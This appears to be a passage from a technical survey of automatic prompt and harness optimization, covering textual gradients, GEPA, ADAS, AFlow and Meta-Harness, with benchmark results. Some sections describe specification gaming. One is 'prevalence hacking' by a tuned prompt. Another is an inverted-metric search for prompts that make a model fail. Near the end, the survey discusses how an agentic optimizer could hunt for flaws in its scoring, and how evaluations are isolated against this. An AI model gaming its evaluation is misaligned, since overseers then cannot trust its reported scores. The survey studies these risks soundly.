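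Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy after beginning a project that relied on it. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: GPQA, arithmetic with invented operations, and Web of Lies, which asks which of several people are telling the truth. They ran most versions 30 times without validation and five times with it.

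Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones and found no significant drop in test accuracy on any task, although wrong answers should make the prompt worse if criticism works like a gradient. Removing the answers lowered accuracy on Web of Lies when there was no validation. They think the criticism mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding "unknown" as an answer, and rarely to lessons from particular questions. That fits the earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which fake errors usually worked about as well as real ones.

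Long training gave a similar result. After 10 passes through 30 questions, the tuned prompts did no better on those questions than after the first pass, whereas a neural network would normally start to memorize them. Tuning on consistently wrong answers didn't lead the prompts to produce those answers either, even though a short prompt could have stated the rule used for GPQA, where the wrong answer was always the option after the correct one.

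Melcer and colleagues also replaced the chain of criticism with a single request to improve the prompt based on the results. The chain did significantly better in only one of six comparisons, on Web of Lies without validation. But these prompts each belonged to a single module, so the criticism had few steps to pass back through. A pipeline with many steps might benefit more from the chain, as one did from OptoPrime's graph.

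The study is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones, so correct answers could still have helped a little. With 30 runs per version, its main tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, but with five runs the chance was only 12%. The study also used only one model. The training examples had some use, since criticism based on them beat a simple request to "improve" the prompt on arithmetic, and on Web of Lies when there was no validation.

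Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe differentiation and gradients as a metaphor for written feedback. *ToolGrad* (2025), which applies the method to generating training data, also notes that the feedback is not a mathematical gradient. The TextGrad paper defends the analogy as a source of techniques. TextGrad combines comments from several examples, as neural network training combines gradients over a batch. It can also show the model earlier versions of a text, an analogue of momentum, which carries some of the previous steps into the next one. *DLPO* (2025) extends the comparison with neural network training. In *Automatically optimizing language model optimizers*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tune the optimizer itself, as the TextGrad paper had suggested.

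Melcer and colleagues agree that these methods often improve prompts, but they object to the explanation of why. That explanation affects which techniques developers expect to work. For example, more data and more steps usually help a neural network, but *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) describes the effect of more training data on textual gradients as unclear.

When a neural network has several objectives, engineers can compare their gradients numerically and adjust the ones that conflict. This technique doesn't carry over to TextGrad, because its gradients are written comments, not vectors. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used TextGrad to tune prompts for models that judge text by several criteria. When one request had to cover all the criteria, the criticism's focus on the task fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Tuning instructions separately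 for each criterion and then merging them lowered the judge's rank correlation from 0.305 to 0.220.

### A false criticism that raised the score

One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for Web of Lies came from a mistaken criticism. In this run, a second language model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. The executor had answered "unknown" to every question in a batch. For one puzzle, the judge's feedback stated that all three people were telling the truth, although the puzzle did not determine whether one of them was. The proposer inferred more broadly that the puzzles always have definite answers. The tuned prompt stated this as fact and told the executor never to accept "unknown" too early.

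The claim is false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset. When the criticism used the real answers, the prompts usually contained more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The executor often stopped early anyway and scored lower.

Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking because the prompt exploits how common each answer is. They traced it to what looked like an honest mistake in the feedback. The part of the prompt responsible for the gain made a claim about the puzzles and didn't mention a score, so an executor could follow it while trying only to solve the puzzles. The same frozen prompt would probably lower the executor's accuracy on puzzles where "unknown" was often correct.

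## How GEPA rewrites prompts by reading execution records

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues released in 2025 and presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, sends a language model the records of a few runs, along with the evaluator's comments on them, and requests a new prompt for one module. Each rewrite takes a single request, whereas TextGrad generates criticism of a pipeline one link at a time. Like Promptbreeder, GEPA keeps a population of candidates and makes altered copies of them. "Pareto" refers to its rule for choosing which candidates to copy.

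### The algorithm, step by step

GEPA needs two sets of examples. The proposer reads records of runs on the feedback set, while the Pareto set provides only scores. In the 2025 experiments, these were the training and validation data, respectively.

1. The candidate pool, which is the list of pipeline versions GEPA can build on, starts with only the original pipeline. GEPA runs it on every Pareto example and stores each score separately.
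2. GEPA picks a version from the pool, using a rule based on the stored scores.
3. It picks one module to change. The modules take turns.
4. It draws a minibatch from the feedback set, by default three examples.
5. It runs the chosen version on the minibatch. From each run it keeps the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and the evaluator's comments.
6. The proposer receives the module's current prompt and all this material, and writes a new prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflection.
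7. GEPA runs the pipeline with the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score has not risen, it discards the new version.
8. If the average has risen, the new version joins the pool with a note of its parent, and GEPA scores it on every Pareto example.
9. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 8 until the budget runs out, then returns the version with the highest average on the Pareto set.

The comments come from a feedback function, $\mu_f$, which extends the metric $\mu$. Many evaluators produce useful text before they compute a score. A compiler, for example, reports why a program failed, and $\mu_f$ passes on that report, while $\mu$ alone would return only a 0. For HotpotQA, $\mu_f$ lists the relevant documents that the pipeline still hasn't found after each search. For IFBench, it lists the constraints that the answer met and those it missed. In DSPy's version of GEPA, the developer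 writes the comments into the metric. If the metric returns only a number, the proposer gets a one-line comment stating the score.

Suppose it is the query module's turn, and the minibatch includes the question about Caniçal's archipelago. The record shows that the first search found that Caniçal is on Madeira, but the second query just repeated the question. The evaluator's feedback lists the page about Madeira as still missing. GEPA's proposer gets the name of the missing page directly, whereas TextGrad would have to pass this diagnosis back through several separate criticisms. The proposer therefore only has to work out a general rule, such as searching for the larger place that a passage mentions. If the old prompt got one of the three questions right and the new one gets two, GEPA adds the new version to the pool.

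The request to the proposer is mostly about the task. The proposer has to describe in detail what the executor must do, based on the examples, and include any specialized facts the executor might not have later and any general strategy that worked. This helps explain why GEPA's instructions are often long and specific. The proposer sees the scores, but the new prompt doesn't need to mention them.

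A new prompt can easily pass a test on three examples by luck. If the old and new prompts would each answer half of all questions correctly, the new one still has about a 34% chance of getting more of the three right. Chen and colleagues, who developed AdaGEPA, point out that a prompt that passes this test may do no better than its parent on the full validation set. But the test saves rollouts. On HotpotQA, with 300 validation examples, a rewrite that fails the test uses only six rollouts, while one that passes uses 306. The budget of 6,871 rollouts was enough to validate at most 21 rewrites, so GEPA needed a way to screen out bad ones.

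### How GEPA chooses a version to build on

A greedy optimizer always builds on the version with the highest average score. GEPA instead identifies the versions that score best on each Pareto example. Here are three versions and their scores on four examples.

| Version | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Average | Examples where it is best | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.4 |
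| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.4 |

A and C tie on the first example, so both get credit for it. If $f_k$ is the number of examples on which version $k$ has the best score, GEPA picks it with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

The counts add up to 5, so the probabilities are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Greedy selection would never pick B because its average is too low. But B solves an example that the others don't, so its prompt may contain a useful rule that theirs lack.

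Before counting, GEPA removes dominated versions. One version dominates another if it scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A fourth version with scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) would tie with A for the best score on the first example, but A beats it on the third, so GEPA would drop it. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier.

Examples that are too hard or too easy for every version make the choice more even, because all versions tie for best. If no version solves a fifth example, all three score 0 on it, and their probabilities become 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8. Luck can also keep a weak version in the pool, since it needs only one correct guess on an example that the others fail. The final choice depends on the average score, so a version like B can contribute descendants but will not itself win.

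Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3 8B by replacing it with two others and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Beam search, which ProTeGi uses, keeps the four versions with the highest average scores. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Best average only | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
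| Four best averages | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

In one greedy search, the first rewrite clearly improved the prompt, but GEPA used the rest of its budget trying and failing to improve it further. The Pareto rule did best on all four tasks. Some of its leads are small compared with the standard error of a score on 300 questions, which is nearly 3 points, but its average lead of more than 6 points is harder to attribute to the choice of test questions. Results could also vary between repeated searches, and the table gives no margins of error for this.

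### Merging two versions

GEPA can also combine two versions without calling the proposer. Suppose one version has a better prompt for the query module, another has a better prompt for the answer module, and both descend from the same earlier version. The merge takes the changed prompt from each. If a module's prompt changed in both versions, the merge uses the higher-scoring version's prompt.

The two versions must share an ancestor that scores no better than either of them, and neither can descend from the other. At least one module must have changed since that ancestor in only one of the two. These conditions are strict enough that merges are rare. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five per run.

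With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average score on six tests from 65.22% to 66.36%. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average from 54.85% to 52.40%, and the IFBench score fell to 28.23%, well below the untuned pipeline's. Agrawal and colleagues used the same settings for both models, and they suggest that this made the merges come at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B. Merging helps most after the search has produced several good versions with different strengths. DSPy turns merging on by default.

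### Benchmark results

The main experiments compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model answer each question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to favor the answers that scored above the group's average. GRPO ran for 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA's budget was close to MIPROv2's and ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent.

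| Test | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

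GEPA scored highest on every test except AIME, where GRPO led by 6 points. AIME has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so that lead amounts to nine of 150 answers.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.03% to 65.22%. TextGrad reached 59.14%, MIPROv2 58.67% and Trace's OptoPrime 56.30%. TextGrad and OptoPrime received the same metric and comments as GEPA, except the separate comments for each module, which neither optimizer supports. Running GEPA on all six tasks cost $86, compared with $76 for MIPROv2.

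GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Agrawal and colleagues say in their abstract that it leads by more than 10 points, which is true of some individual tests but not of the average. Their example, a 12-point lead on AIME, comes from the test on which MIPROv2 made Qwen3 8B worse than it was without tuning.

In the 2024 MIPRO experiments, demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. GEPA tunes only instructions, yet it beat MIPROv2, which tunes both. Agrawal and colleagues credit GEPA's design and newer models' greater ability to follow instructions and learn from mistakes. MIPROv2's results partly support the explanation about newer models. When it tuned only instructions for GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 57.14%, just 1.5 points less than when it also tuned demonstrations. The effect of demonstrations varied widely by task. They raised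 MIPROv2's HotpotQA score from 38.00% to 58.00% and lowered its PUPA score from 91.85% to 83.37%. Demonstrations also make prompts longer. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes the tuned pipeline cheaper to run.

### Running GEPA with the metric inverted

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to find prompts that make a model do worse. They inverted the metric, so a prompt scored higher when the model solved fewer problems. The optimizer could add irrelevant information, but the prompt had to keep everything needed to solve the problem and could not contradict the task. On the held-out AIME 2025 problems, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% with an ordinary prompt to 10% with the tuned one.

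The tuned prompt still included the instruction to answer in the required format, but it was mixed with unrelated facts. Most of GPT-5 Mini's responses ended with the placeholder from that instruction instead of an answer. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the distracting facts had caused the model to misread the instruction. They suggest using such prompts to test how reliable a model is.

The experiment shows that GEPA selects for whatever the metric scores higher, even wrong answers. However, the experiment changed more than the metric, because the optimizer was also instructed on what kind of text to add. The optimizer could select for errors without the executor sharing that objective. The executor's prompt never told it to fail, and it made errors because it misread an instruction.

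### Comparing prompt tuning with reinforcement learning

GEPA's largest advantage over GRPO was that it needed fewer rollouts. It matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task. GRPO reduces each run to a number, so it needs many runs to identify what works, whereas GEPA's proposer can learn from a single comment which document is missing.

That comment also gives GEPA extra information, which makes it harder to say which method learns better. GEPA led by 19.0 points on HotpotQA and 13.7 on HoVer, where the feedback identified missing documents. On the two mathematics tests, which used a single module and no search, it led by 0.7 points on one and trailed by 6 on the other. So part of GEPA's advantage probably comes from detailed feedback about the intermediate steps, and a reinforcement learning method that rewarded each successful search might narrow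 the gap.

The abstract's claim that GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO fits the IFBench result, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But on that test GEPA scored only 1.7 points above the untuned model and GRPO scored slightly below it, so the ratio compares a small gain with no gain.

GRPO may also have needed a longer run, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their main comparison used GRPO with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. When they repeated the comparison on a simpler version of HoVer and used GRPO to train all of the model's weights, the gap was similar. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation for GEPA's lead on HoVer, but this test doesn't settle the question for the other tasks. The results are good evidence that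 prompt tuning is better when rollouts are scarce and feedback is detailed, but weaker evidence about which method would win with many more rollouts.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) compared a simple prompt optimizer with GEPA and GRPO on interactive games. The two prompt optimizers performed about equally well, but GRPO did better on some tasks that were less suited to prompt tuning, possibly because a prompt can state a rule or strategy but can't easily teach a skill that takes practice. GRPO's lead on AIME with Qwen3 8B fits this explanation, although GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the same test by 10 points.

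*GFlowPO* (2026) describes an optimizer that uses scores to train the proposer's weights, while the executor follows the resulting prompts. GEPA was competitive early on, partly because GFlowPO uses its first 400 prompt evaluations to collect data before training. On the Letters List task, GEPA finished at 77.0% and GFlowPO at 95.3%. The paper suggests using GEPA to collect the initial data but does not test this.

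*P²O* (2026) combines GEPA with GRPO. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong every time. P²O uses GEPA to find prompts that help the model solve some of these questions, then trains the weights on the results. During training, its rewards stayed above those of ordinary GRPO, validation accuracy also improved, and the number of questions the model could not solve fell steadily. Prompt tuning can therefore supply training examples for reinforcement learning, much as it supplied successful runs for DSPy's BetterTogether.

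### Does GEPA need such an elaborate search?

Chang and Chen's optimizer, NPO, repeatedly has a language model, the proposer, revise the current prompt based on feedback from its runs, without keeping a population or Pareto frontier. NPO matched or outperformed GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger proposers. Chang and Chen suggest that good reasoning by the proposer can partly replace an elaborate search.

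This may be consistent with the earlier test of selection rules, in which the small Qwen3 8B model apparently also served as the proposer. A weak proposer writes many poor revisions, so an optimizer benefits from keeping several versions to return to, which a strong proposer may need less often. Chang and Chen describe their results as preliminary, and their comparison doesn't isolate the Pareto rule because NPO differs from GEPA in other ways too.

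The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* also decides when to validate a prompt and when to return to an earlier one. It beat GEPA on every task when both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer and the same number of executor calls. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared random search guided by errors, a genetic algorithm and a group of agents on three benchmarks, and none was best on all three. The agents did not always beat the random search, so a developer can't assume the most sophisticated method will work best.

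GEPA's lead over other prompt optimizers also depends on the tasks. *PrefPO* (2026) compared methods on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using GPT-5 as GEPA's proposer. PrefPO, the paper's own optimizer, did best on four tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. PrefPO averaged 87.5% and GEPA 87.0%. These are short reasoning tasks, so GEPA has less opportunity to use detailed feedback on intermediate steps than it does on HotpotQA.

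GEPA can fail when it starts from a bad prompt. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that GEPA, starting from a defective prompt, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 23.81% to 13.50%. GEPA normally keeps the original prompt in its pool, so this drop suggests that validation scores predicted test performance poorly. The paper's alternative, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt. VISTA proposes separate explanations for the errors, tests them in parallel, and sometimes restarts from a random point. GEPA builds every new prompt on an earlier one, which can make a fault in the original harder to remove.

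Before settling on replacing one example per minibatch in AdaGEPA, Chen and colleagues tried filling the whole minibatch with difficult or neglected examples. This produced better prompts early in the search but did not consistently improve the final result. They suspect that fixing a few hard cases can leave other errors in place or damage behaviour that was already correct. Their first study of AdaGEPA used the task of tracking what a user wants during a conversation. The prompts AdaGEPA found with half the budget did better on new conversations than those GEPA found with the full budget.

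Careless data splits can make GEPA's improvement look much larger than it is. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a GEPA search on a question-asking module appeared to raise its score by 87%, but the researchers had used the same examples to choose the winning prompt and to measure its gain. On 24 new tasks the gain was only 0.027, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.49$). The original prompt did as well as the winning one when the researchers padded it to the same length with meaningless text. A second search, with separate data for tuning, selection and the final test, found nothing better than the original prompt.

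A real gain in score can come with drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B's play in a game. The tuned prompt raised the model's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, but made its play much more repetitive. Over 200 games against a rule-based opponent, the model produced 96 different sequences of moves without GEPA's prompt and six with it.

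## How Meta-Harness searches over the code around a model

GEPA can rewrite every prompt in a pipeline, but a person still decides how many searches to run, what each module reads, and what happens when a step fails. These choices are part of the harness, the code around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has, and how its calls are ordered. An optimizer has to write programs to tune the harness as well.

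### From prompts to whole programs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had GPT-4 write complete designs in Python. Their method, ADAS, keeps an archive of designs with their scores, starting with hand-made ones such as a debate between copies of a model. In each round, GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice. ADAS runs the program on validation data, has GPT-4 try to fix any crashes, and adds the design to the archive.

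GPT-3.5 executed the designs. On school math problems in several languages, the best design after 30 rounds scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the debate and 30.6% for a prompt tuned with OPRO. On graduate-level science questions, it led the best hand-made design by 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, also searched over code, but thought a growing list of past designs gave the model too little guidance. AFlow arranges its programs in a tree, where each program differs from its parent by one change, such as an added majority vote. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose which lines of play to explore. AFlow usually builds on a high-scoring program but sometimes returns to a weaker one or to the blank template it started from. It shows the proposer which earlier changes to the chosen program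 helped and which did not.

With GPT-4o-mini as executor, AFlow averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-made method. ADAS averaged 67.2%, below the 72.8% from asking the model once. That casts doubt on how well ADAS works in general, although Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves, with a different executor and mostly different tasks from the original ADAS experiments. *HierFlow* (2026) still uses a small tree search to write the code for each part of a workflow.

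ADAS gave its proposer past programs and their scores, but no records of what happened when they ran. Hu and colleagues suggested that future work add these records, and Meta-Harness is built around them.

### How Meta-Harness works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent as the proposer in *Meta-Harness*. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, opening files, running commands and editing code. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6.

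1. Meta-Harness scores a few existing harnesses on the search set, which is the set of examples it uses for tuning.
2. It saves a folder for each harness with the source code, the scores and a full record of every run, including prompts, tool calls and outputs.
3. The proposer looks through the folders, works out why earlier harnesses failed, and writes one or more new ones.
4. A quick check rejects programs that don't work with the rest of the system.
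5. Meta-Harness scores the remaining programs on the search set and saves a new folder for each.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best harnesses, and the researchers test them.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. As in prompt tuning, the goal is the highest expected score with the model's weights fixed, but a whole program $H$ replaces the set of prompts $\Pi$ in the formula.

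Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing which harness to build on. The proposer may start from any earlier harness, combine several or write a new one. It often starts from a strong earlier one.

Meta-Harness keeps a Pareto frontier so that the developer can choose between harnesses, for example between one that is more accurate and one that gives the model less text. GEPA also keeps a Pareto frontier, but uses it to decide which versions to copy.

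Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Lee and colleagues estimate about 8,000 for GEPA and 2,000 for OPRO. No model could read all the saved folders at once, so the agent has to search them. In one run it opened a median of 82 files per round, 41% of them source code and 40% execution records.

### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness on text classification, mathematics and computer tasks. For the first three rows of the table, the baseline is the strongest standard method; for the last two, it is the hand-made harness that the search started from. All scores are percentages.

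| Test | Executor | Baseline | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classification datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9 (ACE) | 48.6 |
| Nine new classification datasets | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.2 (ACE) | 73.1 |
| 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems | Average of five models | 38.1 (dense retrieval) | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 (Terminus-KIRA) | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 (Terminus-KIRA) | 37.6 |

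In the classification tests, the model receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness stores information from them and selects what to show the model later. The three tasks are predicting criminal charges, diagnosing diseases from symptoms, and identifying the ingredients of a chemical reaction. ACE, the hand-made baseline, builds written notes from experience. Meta-Harness beat ACE overall while using 11,400 tokens of context instead of 50,800. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On chemistry, Meta-Harness scored 14% and ACE 16%.

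The winning classification harness is simple enough to describe. Suppose it has to diagnose a patient with a throbbing headache. It builds a single prompt in three parts:

- a list of all the possible diagnoses
- for each diagnosis, the past case most similar to this one
- pairs of very similar cases with different diagnoses, such as two headaches with different causes.

The first two parts show the model all its options, and the pairs show where two diagnoses are easy to confuse. Ordinary code finds the similar cases by comparing their words. A harness at the low-context end of the frontier asks the model for a first guess, retrieves five cases that support it and five with other labels, and then asks the model to keep or revise the guess. It scored 40.1%, close to ACE, with about an eighth as much context as the winning harness.

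For mathematics, the harness could look up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000. Meta-Harness tried 109 retrieval programs on 250 problems, and the researchers tested the best one on 200 new problems. The winning program sorts problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and uses a different search for each. It raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over no retrieval, compared with 3.4 points for an ordinary keyword search. Dense retrieval, which matches problems by meaning, raised accuracy by 4.0 points when it supplied five examples, but by only 0.3 when it supplied one. Random examples lowered accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B. So the examples had to be relevant, but simpler ways of finding them gave most of the gain. Lee and colleagues describe all five test models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the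 harness, so only the other four test whether it carries over to new models.

TerminalBench-2 has 89 difficult command-line tasks for agents. The search and the final test used the same tasks, because Lee and colleagues thought that splitting such a small and expensive benchmark would weaken the search. They checked for overfitting by reading the harnesses and scanning them for text from particular tasks. These checks could catch a memorized answer, but not a harness that happened to suit these 89 tasks. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness beat Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks, and another hand-made harness, ForgeCode, had a reported score of 81.8%. With Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness beat the best reported competitor, Goose, by 2.1 points. These results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

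The gains should also be compared with what the same amount of computation could achieve without a new harness, for example by letting the model try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) makes that comparison and tests harnesses on held-out tasks. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, cites this paper as evidence that harness searches can overfit badly and may do no better than using more computation on each task.

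### Do the execution records help?

Lee and colleagues compared Meta-Harness with other optimizers on the three classification datasets. Each used Opus 4.6 as proposer and tested the same number of harnesses. OpenEvolve is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs, and TTT-Discover uses a different rule for choosing which program to revise. "Independent attempts" means sampling new harnesses from the same starting point without learning from earlier ones. The table also includes two versions of Meta-Harness that receive less information. Scores are percent accuracy on the search set.

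| Optimizer | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Independent attempts | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness, with summaries instead of records | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness, full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Without the records, Meta-Harness did no better than independent attempts. Adding summaries did not help, possibly because they left out the details that explained a failure. With the full records, its median harness beat the best one from any other method. OPRO's proposers had gained little from seeing scores, and this test suggests that an agent can gain much more from seeing full records of what happened. But these scores are on the examples used for tuning, and the full version could read far more text per round, so the same number of tests did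 not mean the same amount of computation.

Snowflake's CoCoEvolve optimizer also uses a coding agent. In Snowflake's own tests, it raised an agent's accuracy on hard data-analysis questions from 21.6% to 92.8%, compared with 78.4% for Meta-Harness.

### How well current models optimize harnesses

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how good different models are at this job. The optimizer gets a simple starting harness and a limited number of test runs. It can see detailed results on 20% of the examples and only an average score on another 40%. It then submits one harness, which a separate server scores on the remaining 40%. The result is the normalized gain,

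$$g = \frac{s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{start}}}{1 - s_{\text{start}}},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved. If the starting harness scores 0.4 and the final one 0.7, then $g = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. A negative value means the optimizer made the harness worse.

The tasks were answering questions about office documents (OfficeQA), researching questions in a fixed collection of texts (BrowseComp-Plus), working in a command line (Terminal-Bench), and acting as a general assistant (GAIA). These gains are averages over two runs in which every model used the same coding tool, OpenCode.

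| Optimizer model | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Opus 5 was clearly the best, and GPT-5.6 Terra's gains on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench were too small to distinguish from noise. The three models in between are hard to rank. The choice of coding tool also mattered, though less than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.29 to 0.49 with Codex, OpenAI's own tool. In a separate comparison of five successive GPT models on OfficeQA, the gain rose with each model, from 0.03 to 0.49.

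The starting harnesses were deliberately weak, and GAIA's did not work at all. Ursekar and colleagues also scored several existing harnesses that nobody had tuned for these tasks, which gives a better idea of how good the results are. The middle column shows the highest average gain from any combination of model and coding tool in the main comparison, converted back into an ordinary score.

| Task | Starting harness | Best optimized harness | Best existing harness |
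|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

On three tasks, the best optimizer brought a poor harness to about the level of a good existing one, but on Terminal-Bench it fell well short of that level. A developer who starts with a good harness can therefore expect much smaller gains, as in the TerminalBench-2 results for Meta-Harness.

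Most submitted harnesses scored lower on the test set than the best validation score from the search. Repeatedly selecting harnesses by validation score can cause this, although the test examples may also have been harder. Either way, a search score alone doesn't reliably predict how a harness will perform on new tasks.

The optimizers that tried changing more parts of the harness, such as the tools, the step limit and the error handling, tended to do better on all four tasks. Those that spent more of their time reading evaluation results tended to do worse, and they rarely opened the detailed records. This seems to conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment, where the records were decisive. But optimizers may read more because they are struggling, so the correlation doesn't show that reading does harm. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the short result for each example was often enough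 to locate a failure. The Meta-Harness experiment is better evidence of cause because it directly changed the information available to the proposer, but it covered only one kind of task and one proposer.

### A proposer that tries to raise the score

The log of a TerminalBench-2 search shows how the agent works. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two new harnesses each fixed suspected bugs and told the executor to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the agent noticed that both harnesses included the cleanup instructions, and concluded that these had led the executor to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept only the bug fixes from the first new harness. This third harness scored 63.3%.

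The next three harnesses also scored below the starting one. Two changed the prompt or the way the executor finishes a task, and the third was meant to save turns by waiting for slow commands before calling the model again. The agent then decided to leave the existing parts alone and add a command that runs before the executor's first turn. The command lists the available files, programming languages and memory so that the executor doesn't waste turns looking for them. The resulting harness was the best of the search. In the next round, the agent predicted that combining it with the bug fixes from the first harness would add 1 to 3 points.

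Earlier optimizers relied mostly on the surrounding loop to raise the score. OPRO prompted its model for a high-scoring instruction and ADAS told GPT-4 to "maximize the specified performance metrics", but each model could only write a proposal, which the program then tested. The Meta-Harness agent deliberately pursues the score itself. It forms a theory about what is holding the score down, designs a change to test that theory, and tries something else when it fails. This is goal-directed behavior in the ordinary sense. The agent's written reasoning may not fully reflect why it made each choice, but its edits followed the same pattern. It was doing what its instructions asked, so this behavior is no sign of a hidden aim.

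This makes the security of the evaluation more important. A loop that only keeps high-scoring prompts can find a flaw in the metric by chance, but an agent with access to files and a command line could search for one. Lee and colleagues tell the agent which files it may change and recommend running the evaluation outside the agent, though mainly because that is simpler. Ursekar and colleagues enforce the separation by keeping the test examples out of the agent's workspace and preventing it from changing the scoring program or the model being tested. They call the benchmark resistant to hacking rather than hack-proof, since an agent could still learn quirks of the scoring from repeated feedback.

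The search agent tries to raise a benchmark score, but the harness it produces need not contain that goal. The harness from the TerminalBench-2 search adds about 80 lines of code that collect facts about the computer, and it includes no benchmark score or instruction to raise one. The executor is also an agent, but its instructions are to complete the task it is given.

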